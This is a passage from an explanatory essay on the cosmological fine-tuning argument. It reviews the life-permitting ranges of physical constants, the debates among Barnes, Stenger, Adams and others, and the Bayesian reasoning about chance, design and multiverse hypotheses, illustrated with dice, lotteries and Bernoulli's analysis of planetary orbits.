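# Fine-Tuned Parameters as Evidence: Improbability, Priors, Design and the Multiverse

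## What is a fine-tuned parameter, and what is inferred from it?

Fine-tuning for life is the claim that some of the basic numbers in physics permit life only within ranges that are very narrow compared with the values that physical theory allows. If the claim is right, a slightly stronger force or a slightly heavier particle would have left a universe without stars, or without atoms, and so without living things of any kind. Brandon Carter, Bernard Carr, Martin Rees, John Barrow and Frank Tipler worked out many of the classic cases in the 1970s and 1980s. Some philosophers and theologians hold that a life-permitting universe is too improbable to be due to chance, and infer that a designer chose the numbers. Others infer that many universes exist with different numbers, and that we live in a habitable one because we could not live anywhere else. The term "fine-tuning" is neutral between these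 inferences because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, its use in this debate does not require a tuner.

### Parameters and life-permitting ranges

A parameter, or constant, is a number that a physical theory contains but does not predict. The equations of particle physics include the mass of the electron, but they work just as well with a heavier electron, so physicists have to measure the mass. Tegmark, Aguirre and colleagues (2005), in *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters*, counted 31 such numbers. Twenty-six belong to the standard model of particle physics, which covers all the known particles and every force except gravity. They include the strengths of the forces, the numbers that set the particles' masses, and angles that govern how one kind of quark or neutrino changes into another. The other five belong to cosmology: the density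 of dark energy, the amounts of ordinary matter, dark matter and neutrinos per photon, and the size of the small variations in density in the early universe from which galaxies grew.

All 31 are pure numbers, without units. This matters because a constant with units, such as Newton's gravitational constant, can have any numerical value, given a suitable choice of metres, kilograms and seconds. Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, therefore calls the question of how probable its value is ill-posed until something else fixes the units. The usual remedy is Planck units, which combine the speed of light, the gravitational constant and Planck's constant. The Planck mass, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV (a GeV is a little more than the mass-energy of a proton), marks the scale at which physicists expect quantum effects in gravity to matter and stop trusting their present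 theories.

Many of the 31 parameters make no difference to life. The mass of the top quark, for example, plays no part in chemistry or in stars today. Adams (2019), in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, cuts the particle-physics list to seven: the masses of the electron, the up quark and the down quark, and the strengths of the four forces, now including gravity.

The life-permitting range of a parameter is the set of values for which a universe with our laws could contain life of any kind. Nobody can calculate directly whether life would arise in a universe with different parameter values, so physicists calculate whether such a universe would have stable nuclei, long-lived stars, planets and galaxies. Adams counts a universe as viable if these structures can form in it, and assumes that observers would follow. This assumption may be too generous, since the structures might exist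 without life, or too strict, since life might not need all of them. Barnes (2011) points out in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Intelligent Life* that fine-tuning does not imply that our universe is the best possible one for life, or that all life must use carbon.

### Two examples

The cosmological constant measures the energy density of empty space. A positive value makes the expansion of the universe speed up. *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (Barnes 2021) gives its measured value as about 1.2 × 10⁻¹²³ in Planck units. If it were a few orders of magnitude larger, with everything else the same, the expansion would pull matter apart before anything had formed, leaving a thin gas of hydrogen and helium in which particles occasionally collide. A negative value instead makes the universe collapse. At −10⁻⁶⁸, still tiny in Planck units, the collapse would come about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds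 after the big bang.

The Higgs vacuum expectation value is the strength of the Higgs field in empty space, and it sets the masses of the elementary particles. Its measured value is 246 GeV, or 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Planck mass. Barnes reports that Thibault Damour and John Donoghue calculated a life-permitting range of 0.78 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Planck mass, or roughly 0.4 to 1.6 times the actual value. Below this range, the proton and electron of a hydrogen atom would turn into a neutron and a neutrino, so hydrogen would disappear, and above it, nuclei would not hold together.

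Both parameters could change substantially relative to their own values. The Higgs value could rise by half, and the cosmological constant could be ten times larger. These ranges look narrow only when compared with the Planck scale. Adams distinguishes this "hierarchical" tuning from "sensitive" tuning, where a change of a few percent would alter the system, and finds that our universe shows more of the hierarchical kind.

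### How firm are the ranges?

The physicist Victor Stenger attacked the idea of fine-tuning in his 2011 book *The Fallacy of Fine-Tuning*. His general complaint was that writers on the subject change one parameter, hold the rest fixed and conclude that the resulting universe would be lifeless, when changing a second parameter could often compensate for the first change. Suppose that life depends only on the ratio of two parameters. If we plot one against the other, the life-permitting region is a long wedge extending from the origin. Changing only one parameter moves us straight up or across from our universe, so we quickly leave the wedge and don't learn how far it extends.

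Barnes answered this in his 2011 review with a small calculation. Suppose life requires the ratio to stay within 1 percent of its actual value. If one parameter varies alone, over a range as wide as its actual value, about 2 percent of that range permits life. If both vary, and equal areas of the graph get equal probability, the life-permitting wedge covers at most about 1 percent of the graph. Varying the second parameter adds habitable universes, but it adds lifeless ones at least as fast. Barnes acknowledges that the argument assumes a uniform prior, meaning equal probability for intervals of equal length. The opposite mistake would be to multiply the two separate results, which gives 0.04 percent, far too small.

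His other reply was that physicists had already varied several parameters together and found many wedges crossing one another. Stephen Barr and Almas Khan varied the masses of the up and down quarks over about 60 orders of magnitude and applied nine separate conditions. Past one line, neutrons inside nuclei decay and hydrogen is the only stable element. Past another, protons in nuclei capture electrons and atoms collapse. One small region satisfied all nine conditions. Barnes (2017), in *Testing the Multiverse*, says more bluntly that the fine-tuning literature has never varied only one parameter at a time. That may be true of the scientific literature, but Stenger (2012), in *Defending The Fallacy of Fine-Tuning*, says that his target was religious apologetics, where some authors claim that changing any of five parameters by one part in 10⁴⁰ would rule out life.

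In the same reply, Stenger puts his remaining disagreement with Barnes in percentages. He says that most parameters are tuned to 10 or 20 percent at best, while Barnes seems to want 1 to 5 percent, and that neither figure is anywhere near 10⁻⁴⁰. Barnes's review had already objected to measuring a range against the parameter's own value. If a dart lands 3 millimetres from the centre of the board, and could have landed twice as far out and still hit the bullseye, that doesn't make the bullseye large. The bullseye should be compared with the whole area where the dart might have landed. By that standard, a Higgs value with 60 percent of leeway is still extremely confined, provided that the Planck scale is the right upper limit for the values it might have taken. Much of the apparent disagreement over physics is about which range to use for this comparison.

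The physics is also disputed, and the ranges have grown. Many earlier authors required that deuterium (a proton bound to a neutron) be stable and that two protons not bind to each other, because they expected stars to fail otherwise. These two conditions confine the strength of the strong nuclear force to within about 15 percent. Adams drops both. Calculations of stellar structure show that if protons bound in pairs, stars would have central temperatures of about 1 million degrees, compared with 15 million in the Sun, but would otherwise shine normally. Without stable deuterium, stars would have other sources of energy, including gravitational contraction. The permitted range for the strong force then widens to a factor of about a thousand. Barnes conceded in 2011 that paired protons might not be clearly disastrous, but he still maintained in his 2021 survey that stable stars could not form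 without deuterium, so the need for deuterium remains in dispute. Some of Barr and Khan's nine conditions are of the kind that Adams rejects.

Adams finds similar results for other parameters. The fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, can vary over about four orders of magnitude, and the strength of gravity over more than ten. The down quark's mass is among the tightest cases, with a factor of about seven. Adams remarks that tuning a radio to an FM station, which takes a precision of one part in 500, demands far more precision than tuning a universe. Barnes's dartboard objection applies to this comparison too, because Adams measures each range against the parameter's own value. Adams also stresses that the huge gaps between scales remain. For example, gravity has to be much weaker than electromagnetism in any universe with working stars.

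Letting parameters vary together matters most for the cosmological constant. If the early unevenness in density were greater, galaxies would form sooner, and the constant could be about 10¹⁰ times larger. With more matter per photon as well, the upper limit rises by a factor of about 10²¹ in all. Adams also finds that our universe is not optimal for life. A smaller cosmological constant, weaker gravity or a slightly stronger strong force might each have made it more hospitable. With a stronger strong force, beryllium-8, a nucleus that is almost stable, would survive and give stars an easier route to carbon.

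Authors disagree about which constants to vary. According to *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021), some include the gravitational constant and others leave it out, and the degree of tuning "remains unsettled". The life-permitting ranges seem wider than popular accounts suggest, but those for the cosmological constant and the Higgs value still seem tiny compared with the Planck scale.

### Chance, design, many universes, or a better theory

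Three hypotheses compete to explain why the universe permits life. Under the chance hypothesis, there is one universe, and nothing favoured life-permitting values. Under the design hypothesis, an agent chose or influenced the parameters with some aim. Under the multiverse hypothesis, there are many universes, or many regions of one, with differing parameters. Some of these hypotheses are compatible, since a designer might make a multiverse. Tegmark and colleagues list a further response, which they call fecundity: life of some form would emerge under very varied circumstances, so there is no fine-tuning to explain. Stenger holds a similar view.

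The parameters may also turn out not to be free. Albert Einstein hoped for laws so tightly determined that no one could change the value of a constant without destroying the theory. Under such a theory, the question of what other values a constant might have had would not arise. Physics has partial examples. One second after the big bang, the density of the universe had to be within one part in 10¹⁵ of a critical value for it to be anywhere near that value today. Inflation, a proposed burst of very rapid early expansion, would drive the density to the critical value from a wide range of starting points. Some candidate theories that unify the forces would fix most of the particle parameters and leave only three free.

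The larger hope has not fared well. String theory, which many physicists regard as the best candidate for a complete theory, seems to permit, by typical estimates, 10⁵⁰⁰ or more different low-energy worlds, each with its own constants. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) adds that even if all the constants reduced to a single number, its value would still be arbitrary.

### Weighing the hypotheses

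Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for weighing hypotheses against evidence. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E, its odds form is:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

The vertical bar means "given". The last ratio is the odds before considering the evidence. The middle ratio is the likelihood ratio. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying these two ratios gives the odds after considering the evidence.

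*The Fine-Tuning Argument*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame, gives a simple example. An opaque jar holds either 10 or 1,000 balls, numbered in order, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Someone draws a ball at random, and it is number 3. The probability of that draw is 1/10 if the jar holds 10 balls and 1/1,000 if it holds 1,000, so the likelihood ratio is 100 to 1. Because the prior odds were even, the odds are now 100 to 1 that the jar holds 10 balls, a probability of about 99 percent.

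The example works because it assumes that the draw is random. If the person drawing always picked from the ten lowest numbers, number 3 would have a probability of 1/10 whichever jar was used, and drawing it would not be evidence for either jar. We don't know how the constants of physics were "drawn", or whether anything like a draw took place.

The word "prior" has two meanings in this debate, and the jar example uses both. The assumption that each ball is equally likely to come out corresponds to a prior over parameters, which is a probability distribution over the values a constant might have had, assigned before measurement and used to calculate the likelihood. The assumption that the two jars are equally likely corresponds to a prior over hypotheses, which is the probability given to chance, design or a multiverse before the evidence. If large jars were a thousand times more common than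 small ones, the same draw would leave odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the large jar, although the likelihood ratio would still be 100 in favour of the small one. An argument can go wrong over either prior, and justifying one does not justify the other.

For a single parameter, Barnes derives the likelihood on chance from a simple model. The parameter can lie anywhere in a range of width R, with a uniform prior, and the evidence is certain inside a smaller range of width Δ and impossible outside it. Then:

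P(E | chance) ≈ Δ / R

Physicists use the same reasoning where life is not at issue. Suppose one theory allows a parameter any value between 0 and 1, while a rival requires exactly 0.5 because of some symmetry. A rough measurement of 0.45 ± 0.2 favours the rival by only 2.5 to 1, but a measurement of 0.50002 ± 0.00005 favours it by 10,000 to 1. Adding the measured value to the first theory's assumptions would not remove this disadvantage, because it raises the theory's likelihood to 1 but lowers its prior probability by the same factor of 10,000.

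When the evidence is that the universe permits life, Δ is the width of the life-permitting range. If the Higgs value could have been anything up to the Planck mass, its likelihood on chance is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Adams's more generous limit for life, five times the measured value, raises this to about 10⁻¹⁶. For the cosmological constant, the Notre Dame slides give the widely quoted figure of 1 in 10¹²⁰. Adams's loosest limit would still give a likelihood near 10⁻¹⁰⁰, though a proper calculation would then have to average over the other parameters as well. If the formula is accepted, these disagreements about physics make little difference, because the likelihoods are tiny under either set of limits.

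This inference can be questioned on three grounds. It requires R to be finite, but some parameters may have no upper limit. It spreads probability evenly over a range of width R, but the expectations particle physicists work with, known as naturalness, have a different origin and need not agree with an even spread. It also supplies only one of the numbers that Bayes' theorem requires. A likelihood of 10⁻¹²⁰ on chance has no evidential weight until someone estimates how probable a life-permitting universe would be on design or on a multiverse.

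## When does an improbable outcome count against chance?

A tiny probability is not in itself evidence against chance. A pack of 52 cards can be laid out in 52! (52 × 51 × 50 × … × 1) different orders, so whichever order a thorough shuffle produces had a probability of 1/52!, or about 10⁻⁶⁸. Nobody takes this improbability alone as a sign that the shuffle was rigged, because some order had to come up and all of them were equally improbable.

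Critics, including M. C. Bradley in *Religious Studies* in 2001, have used this observation against fine-tuning arguments. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had made a similar complaint in 1990, arguing that any complex historical outcome is absurdly unlikely, but "something has to happen". If the constants of physics have to take some values, and all sets of values are equally improbable, ours seem to need no more explanation than the order of the cards.

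The comparison with card orders isn't exact, because the fine-tuning argument concerns a range of values, not one precise value. Universes that permit life and universes that don't form two classes with unequal probabilities. But we can also sort card orders into classes. The orders that begin with the same ten cards as the one on the table have a combined probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is about the probability of a life-permitting Higgs value under a uniform prior up to the Planck mass. The critics can therefore ask why the class of life-permitting universes deserves attention when this class of card orders doesn't.

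### Comparing chance with a rival

The usual answer is that evidence counts against a hypothesis only in comparison with another. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who called the critics' reasoning "annoyingly obtuse", gave an example in 1993. You have to draw one straw from a bundle of 1,048,576 straws of different lengths, and someone will kill you instantly unless you draw the shortest. You draw the shortest and survive. If the draw was random, the probability of this was about one in a million, the same as for drawing the 256,057th-shortest straw. Van Inwagen thinks you should still conclude that an unknown benefactor rigged the draw.

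The two straws differ in how probable they would be if someone had rigged the draw. The shortest would be probable, because a benefactor would have a reason to give it to you, but nobody has a reason to give you the 256,057th-shortest. The threat of death adds a complication, which also arises in the better-known story of a prisoner who survives a firing squad, but the comparison would work just as well if the shortest straw won a cash prize.

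The philosopher John Leslie expressed the same idea in 1989, when he suggested that the chief reason for thinking a fact needs a special explanation is that we can glimpse "some tidy way" of explaining it. Similarly, the philosopher Roger White holds that an outcome that would be extremely improbable if it arose by chance calls for another explanation when a plausible alternative would make it much less improbable.

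Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson criticised the straw example in 1998, pointing out that our verdict depends on how probable we thought a benefactor was before the draw. Bostrom accepts this in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* (2002) and says that it applies equally to fine-tuning, so if the prior probability of the rival hypothesis is small enough, no realistic amount of evidence will make us believe it.

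Their other objection was that we know roughly how physical causes led to life, whereas van Inwagen tells us nothing about what caused the draw. If you drew the shortest straw because you had drunk exactly two pints of Guinness the night before, you would hardly conclude that someone had made you drink them to save you. Bostrom replies that this is only because such a scheme would be so hard to carry out. Suppose instead that each straw lay at the end of its own railway track, and you reached the shortest because you had boarded a particular train. You would know the causes just as well, but you could still suspect that someone had put you on that train. Knowing the causes weakens the case for rigging only if it makes rigging less plausible.

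### Loaded dice and tailored hypotheses

Suppose that a die lands on six ten times in a row. If the die is fair, the probability of this is 1/6¹⁰, or about one in 60 million. If the die is loaded so that it always lands on six, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 60 million to 1 in favour of loading. If we thought beforehand that one die in a million was loaded in this way, the odds after the ten throws are:

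60,466,176 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 60

It is now about 60 to 1 that the die is loaded, a probability of more than 98 percent.

Now suppose that the ten throws give 3, 1, 6, 4, 4, 2, 5, 1, 6, 2. This run also has a probability of one in 60 million on a fair die. Someone could propose that the die is loaded to give exactly this run. That hypothesis makes the run certain, so the likelihood ratio is again 60 million to 1. If the hypothesis also had a prior probability of one in a million, we would have to believe it, and we would have to believe a similar hypothesis after every ten throws of any die.

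The mistake is in the prior. Before the throws, we had no more reason to expect a die loaded to give this run than one loaded to give any other, and there are 6¹⁰ possible runs. If one die in a million is fixed to give some particular run, we have to divide that one-in-a-million probability among 6¹⁰ hypotheses, which leaves each with less than 2 in 100 trillion. Multiplying this by the likelihood ratio gives odds of one in a million that the die is fixed, the same as before the throws. The result is the same if we treat "the die is fixed to give some run or other" as a single hypothesis, because its likelihood is then 1/6¹⁰, the same as for a fair die.

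The hypothesis that the die always lands on six shares its prior with fewer alternatives. A weight inside a die makes it favour the same face on every throw, so there are six simple ways of loading one. If we divide the one-in-a-million prior equally among the six faces, ten sixes still leave odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of loading.

A hypothesis is tailored to the data when someone has chosen its details to match what happened, with no independent reason for preferring those details to others. Tailoring can raise the likelihood as high as we like, but it lowers the prior to match. The test is whether the hypothesis would have deserved a reasonable share of the prior if we had considered it beforehand. A hypothesis can pass this test even if we think of it only after seeing the data, as most people would think of a loaded die only after seeing several sixes. If a friend had written down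 3, 1, 6, 4, 4, 2, 5, 1, 6, 2 before the throws produced it, we would have good reason to suspect a trick, because the note would single out that run independently of the throws.

Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, gives a related example. Ten sixes would be less improbable if an invisible magician had chosen the outcome, but this doesn't make the magician plausible. The magician might have chosen any outcome, so ten sixes is highly probable only if we also assume that the magician likes sixes, and the prior has to account for that assumption too.

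The same holds for the constants of physics. The hypothesis that a designer wanted the electron to have exactly its measured mass is a tailored hypothesis, and so is the hypothesis that an unknown law requires that mass. The hypothesis that a designer wanted living things may be a better rival to chance, but only if we have some reason, apart from the constants themselves, to think a designer would want living things.

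### What makes an outcome special?

Dice are simple because we know how people cheat with them. It is harder to tell whether a strange-looking outcome favours a rival to chance when we don't know what that rival would be. On 1 October 2022, the Grand Lotto in the Philippines drew 9, 18, 27, 36, 45 and 54 from the numbers 1 to 55. All six are multiples of nine, and the 433 people who had chosen them shared a jackpot of 236 million pesos. The next day, Senator Aquilino Pimentel called the result "strange and unusual" and considered seeking an audit, according to the Senate of the Philippines' *'Katakataka': Pimentel says of PCSO Grand Lotto jackpot result* (2022).

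A fair draw had about a one in 29 million chance of producing these numbers, but the same is true of every other combination. Scientific American's *How math can reveal lottery fraud* describes how the mathematician Terence Tao compared possible explanations. If corrupt officials had chosen the numbers at random in advance and passed them to their friends, the multiples of nine would have been just as improbable as in a fair draw, so the result would not favor either explanation. If the officials were at all cautious, they would have rejected such a conspicuous set, and the result is then evidence that the draw was fair. They would also have had a financial reason to avoid numbers that hundreds of people choose, since the prize was split among 433 winners, who each received only about 545,000 pesos.

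The hypothesis that a faulty machine produced only numerical patterns would have a much higher likelihood. But the draw two days later was 8, 10, 12, 14, 26 and 51, which forms no such pattern. Tao concluded that a useful rival to chance must be reasonably probable to begin with, make the result much more probable than chance does, and remain credible after later events. He found none that met all three conditions. The earlier draw had so many winners because its six numbers lie on a diagonal of the printed ticket, and many people choose numbers that form a line.

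We also make a pattern look rarer than it is when we count only the exact result that came up. There are 275 ways to choose six evenly spaced numbers from 1 to 55, so a fair lottery should draw such a set about once in 105,000 draws. Lotteries around the world hold thousands of draws a year, and newspapers report the unusual results.

Some philosophers have tried to say in general which improbable outcomes should surprise us. Paul Horwich offered one of the most precise accounts in 1982. Suppose that E is the outcome, C is what we believe about the circumstances (for example, that the die is fair), and K is some alternative to C. According to Horwich, as Bostrom sets out the account, E is surprising when four conditions hold:

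- P(E) ≈ 0: we thought E very improbable.
- P(C | E) ≪ P(C): learning E makes C much less probable.
- P(E | K) ≈ 1: E is almost certain on the alternative.
- P(K) is small, but not too small.

Ten sixes meet these conditions if the prior probability that the die is loaded is one in a million. The arbitrary run does not, because the prior probability that the die is loaded to give exactly that run is too small. Horwich's last condition thus excludes hypotheses tailored to the outcome.

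George Schlesinger objected in 1991 that an outcome can be surprising even when we can't think of an alternative to chance. If a tornado touched down in three places and destroyed one house in each, and these were the only three buildings a certain man owned, we would be astonished, perhaps all the more because we couldn't think of an explanation. This is a good objection to Horwich's account of surprise, but a weaker one to the comparative account of evidence. Our astonishment gives us no reason to doubt that the tornado's path was a matter of chance unless we think something could have steered it.

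Bostrom thinks that appealing to surprise adds nothing to the fine-tuning argument. The exact features of a universe containing only a particular pattern of radiation would also be very improbable on chance. That universe would meet Horwich's conditions for being surprising if we simply assumed that a multiverse would make it nearly certain and that observing it would greatly reduce the probability of chance. To avoid this result, defenders of the argument have to show that a multiverse or a designer raises the probability of a life-permitting universe without equally raising the probability of a universe of radiation. If they can show this, their conclusion follows from Bayes' theorem without any mention of surprise.

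Martin Smith (2017), in *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising*, denies that long runs are surprising. The title refers to the opening of Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, where a coin lands heads 92 times in a row. Guildenstern considers several unsettling explanations, but then reflects that each coin is as likely to land heads as tails, so no single throw should surprise anyone. Smith defends his view with a conjunction principle, which holds that if two independent events are each unsurprising, then both of them happening is unsurprising too. One head is unsurprising, so two are, and repeating the step extends the conclusion to 92.

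The word "independent" is important here. If we are certain that the coin is fair, the throws are independent, and one head doesn't change the probability of the next. But we are rarely so certain. If there is even a slight chance that the coin has two heads, each head makes this more probable, which also makes the next head more probable, so the throws are no longer independent from our point of view. Suppose that we give a two-headed coin a probability of one in a billion. Ninety-two heads have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ on a fair coin, so the odds afterwards are about 5 × 10¹⁸ to 1 that the coin has two heads. Smith's principle may be right about what should surprise a person who knows that the coin is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone should go on believing that the coin is fair.

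Other philosophers have proposed that certain facts are striking in themselves. Baras (2020), in *A Strike Against a Striking Principle*, describes their view using a coin that alternates perfectly between heads and tails. They hold that this pattern gives us some reason to think it did not come about by chance. They have used the principle to argue, among other things, that a designer made the universe and that there are many universes. Baras argues against the principle, and in a 2022 book he argues that no single property separates facts that call for explanation from those that don't.

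The comparative view can account for the coin without such a property. A perfect alternation is simple, and people who can control a coin, or who invent their results, might well produce it. This gives the rival hypothesis a reasonable prior and a high likelihood. Both depend on what we know about coins and people, which may not help much with universes. Baras himself says that when we ask about the fundamental conditions of our universe, "we have too little to go on".

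### Bernoulli and the planets

The solar system provides a historical test of this kind of reasoning, because scientists later found out why an apparently improbable arrangement arose. In 1734, Daniel Bernoulli shared a Paris Academy of Sciences prize for work on why the planets' orbits are tilted as they are. He began by asking whether the orbits could lie so close to a single plane by accident. In *Physical and Astronomical Researches*, he compared the orbits of the six known planets in pairs and found that the largest angle, between those of Mercury and the Earth, was 6°54′.

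Two planes can meet at any angle up to 90 degrees, and 6°54′ is about one-thirteenth of this. If the orbits had their positions by chance, each would have about one chance in 13 of lying as close to a given orbit as this. One of the six orbits serves as the reference, and the other five have to lie close to it:

(1/13)⁵ = 1/371,293

Bernoulli also did the calculation in two other ways. In one, he used the fact that a band 6°54′ wide around a sphere covers about one-seventeenth of its surface, which gives 1/17⁵, or one in 1,419,857. In the other, he compared all six orbits with the Sun's equator. The largest angle was 7°30′, one-twelfth of a right angle, which gives 1/12⁶, or one in 2,985,984. He thought this last method was the most correct, but astronomers weren't sure of the position of the Sun's equator, so he kept the second figure. He remarked that a considerably larger or smaller number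 would not change the conclusion.

He was right about that, although his calculation depends on a choice he didn't discuss. When he divided 6°54′ by 90 degrees, he treated every angle as equally likely. We could instead assume that the axis of each orbit is equally likely to point in any direction in space. Small angles are then much rarer, since fewer directions lie close to a given axis than far from it. The chance for each orbit falls from about 1/13 to about 1/138, and the combined probability falls to about one in 50 billion. Both priors are uniform, but the combined probabilities differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Under either prior, the orbits look far too well aligned to be due to chance.

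Bernoulli proposed that an atmosphere around the Sun had drawn the planets towards the plane of its equator. He tested the idea on the comets, which spend nearly all their time far outside any such atmosphere and so should show little alignment. The average tilt of 24 recorded comets was 43°39′, close to the 45 degrees he expected if they had no common plane. His hypothesis thus also accounted for the comets' lack of alignment, which a hypothesis tailored to the six planets would not have done.

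Isaac Newton attributed the arrangement of the planets' orbits to an intelligent and powerful being in 1713, in the second edition of his *Principia*. This was wrong, and astronomers now explain the arrangement by the way planets form. A young star has a rotating disc of gas and dust around it, and planets that grow within the disc orbit in nearly the same plane and in the same direction.

Bernoulli was right to reject chance. He calculated his small probability by assuming that the orbits' positions were independent, which turned out to be false. The planets share a common origin, so once we know the plane of one orbit, the others are likely to lie near it. The calculation was good evidence against six separate accidents, but it couldn't show what the right explanation was, and neither Newton nor Bernoulli found it. The same caution applies to multiplying small probabilities for several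 constants, since a deeper theory might connect them.

### Does everything complicated depend on the constants?

The philosopher Cory Juhl argued in 2006 that we should expect life to depend sensitively on the constants. He called a phenomenon "causally ramified" if it depends on a large and diverse collection of facts, none of which follows from the others. Almost everything larger than a microscopic object is causally ramified. A pebble in a back yard, for example, needs silicon and oxygen, stars to make them, a planet to collect them, and forces that hold solids together. Changing the constants would disrupt one or another of these, so only a narrow range of values permits pebbles. No one argues from a pebble to a designer or a multiverse, and Juhl thinks we have no better reason to argue from life.

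Fumagalli's paper defends the claim that fine-tuning calls for explanation, against this objection and four others. He argues that fine-tuning is real, that it is far more probable if the constants did not take their values purely by chance than if they did, and that we should therefore reject pure chance. He counts a multiverse, a designer, and a future theory that accounts for the constants all as "not chance", and doesn't try to choose among them.

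Fumagalli begins his reply to Juhl with a monkey at a typewriter. If the monkey types all 5,020 letters of the first canto of Dante's *Inferno* without a mistake, we should look for an explanation other than chance, although any other string of 5,020 letters is just as improbable. A person might have arranged the Dante text, and that would make it more probable than chance does, whereas most strings have no such plausible rival explanation. Fumagalli adds that intelligent life is valuable in a way that pebbles aren't, because intelligent beings can explore the cosmos, make moral decisions and think about the meaning of their existence. This would explain why people build fine-tuning arguments on life and not on pebbles.

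Juhl gives a good reason not to be surprised that the life-permitting range is narrow. But a narrow range doesn't explain why the actual constants lie inside it, and the same question arises for the range that permits pebbles. The comparative view answers the pebble example more simply than an appeal to the value of life does, because we have no rival to chance that specifically favours pebbles, whereas some people think they have one that favours life. The appeal to value helps mainly if the rival is a designer, who might care about what is valuable. In a multiverse, the value of life would make no difference to which constants occurred. Fumagalli acknowledges that the appeal may favour some of his rivals over others, but holds that supporting the group is enough.

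However, if we group the rivals together, the probability of a life-permitting universe on "not chance" depends on how much of their prior probability belongs to those that favour life. The group's likelihood is the average of its members' likelihoods, weighted by their prior probabilities. A future theory might well fix the constants at values that rule out life, and including such theories would lower the average. Fumagalli writes in a footnote that fine-tuning is less probable on each rival alone than on all of them together, but this can't be so for rivals that exclude one another, because their likelihoods can't all be below their average.

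The group may still have a much higher likelihood than chance. If only one part in a thousand of its prior went to hypotheses that made a life-permitting universe nearly certain, its likelihood would be about 10⁻³, far greater than the roughly 10⁻¹⁷ that the simple uniform model gives for the Higgs value on chance. Fumagalli can therefore say, as he does, that the argument doesn't need precise probabilities. But it does need the probability on chance to be very small and the prior for "not chance" not to be smaller still. He omits this second requirement when he moves from a high likelihood ratio to rejecting chance, although his example of the invisible magician shows why it matters.

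Fumagalli also considers the objection that explanations have to stop somewhere, so we might as well accept the constants as brute facts. He replies that some facts may have no explanation, but it doesn't follow that the constants are among them. In a comparison he borrows from Barnes, a burglar opens a safe with a 12-digit code. We could say that the burglar had to try some number and happened to try the right one, but we would do better to suspect that someone had revealed the code.

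### Cards, dice and constants

With the safe, as with the cards and dice, we know the possible outcomes and their chances. A 12-digit code has 10¹² possible values, a pack of cards has 52! orders, and a die has six faces. The die's symmetry gives us a reason to treat the faces as equally probable, and we can check this by throwing it many times. We also know something about the alternatives to chance, because people do load dice, rig lotteries and steal codes. Ordinary experience thus supplies both the likelihoods and the priors over hypotheses.

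We have measured only one value of each physical constant, and nobody has observed other universes to see how often different values occur. John Norton, a philosopher of science, objected in 2010 that our theories give no grounds for the constants to have the values they do, and that people turn this lack of grounds into a low probability without justification. Not knowing why a constant has its value is different from knowing that the value was unlikely. Fumagalli answers that a theory might still favour some values over others even if physicists can't derive the exact ones from it, but he doesn't identify a theory that supplies such chances.

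Bernoulli's position was between the dice player's and the cosmologist's. He could not watch planetary systems form, and he had no evidence for treating all angles as equally likely. But two planes can't meet at more than 90 degrees, so he knew the full range of possible angles. For many of the constants, no one has found a corresponding limit.

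## Can a constant that might take any value have a probability?

In the simple model of chance, the probability that a constant permits life is the width of the life-permitting range divided by the width of the range of possible values. For many constants, the possible values have no known limit, and dividing by an infinite width has no obvious meaning. Several mathematical methods avoid this problem, but they are useful only if we know what the resulting number would describe.

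### Chance, logic and belief

A physical chance belongs to a process, such as the decay of a radium atom, and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. So a constant has a physical chance only if some process set its value. Random events in the early universe, governed by deeper laws, may have set the numbers in our present equations. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the usual calculations of fine-tuning don't assume any such process. Physicists change a number in the equations and work out what would follow. *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* (Colyvan, Garfield and Priest 2005) adds that if "physically possible" means consistent with the actual laws and constants, then the actual values are the only possible ones, and their probability is 1.

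A logical probability measures how strongly one statement supports another, regardless of what anyone believes. Logic alone doesn't rule out any value for a constant, so on this reading every real number is possible. We can't find the probability of the life-permitting range by counting the values inside it, because even the shortest interval contains as many real numbers as the whole line. We need a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of values. Length is the familiar measure, but logic doesn't require us to use it, and the lengths change if we write the equations in terms of, say, the square of the constant.

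An epistemic probability is the degree of belief that is reasonable given certain information. A historian can be 70 percent confident that a letter is genuine without supposing that a random process produced it. The historian does need reasons for that figure, such as the paper and the handwriting. Many recent defenders of fine-tuning arguments use probability in this sense. They hold that if we set aside our knowledge that life exists, we should not expect a life-permitting universe.

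Barnes argues that scientists can't avoid probabilities that aren't chances. A radioactive decay may be a chance event, but a theory is either true or false. Scientists still ask how probable a theory such as general relativity is given the evidence, without supposing that it had some chance of coming out true. Barnes treats probability as the degree to which one proposition makes another plausible, regardless of what any individual believes. This is close to the logical sense of probability.

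In *Screams for Explanation*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2018) argues that a strange-looking number needs an explanation only if it is quantifiably unlikely. She doubts that physicists have any basis for calling a constant improbable, because we don't know the probability distribution the constants came from and can't find it by observing only one universe. She adds that changing a parameter is a mathematical operation, not something that can happen in nature.

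Hossenfelder criticizes naturalness arguments in particle physics and cosmology, and she sets fine-tuning for life aside because it "rests on an entirely different logic". But her objection applies to any claim that a life-permitting universe had a low physical chance. It is less damaging to a claim about reasonable belief, because we often have good reasons for confidence about things that happened only once, as in the example of the historian's letter. Her argument does show that the reasons can't come from frequencies, so defenders of fine-tuning have to find them elsewhere.

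### One yellow ball among a hundred

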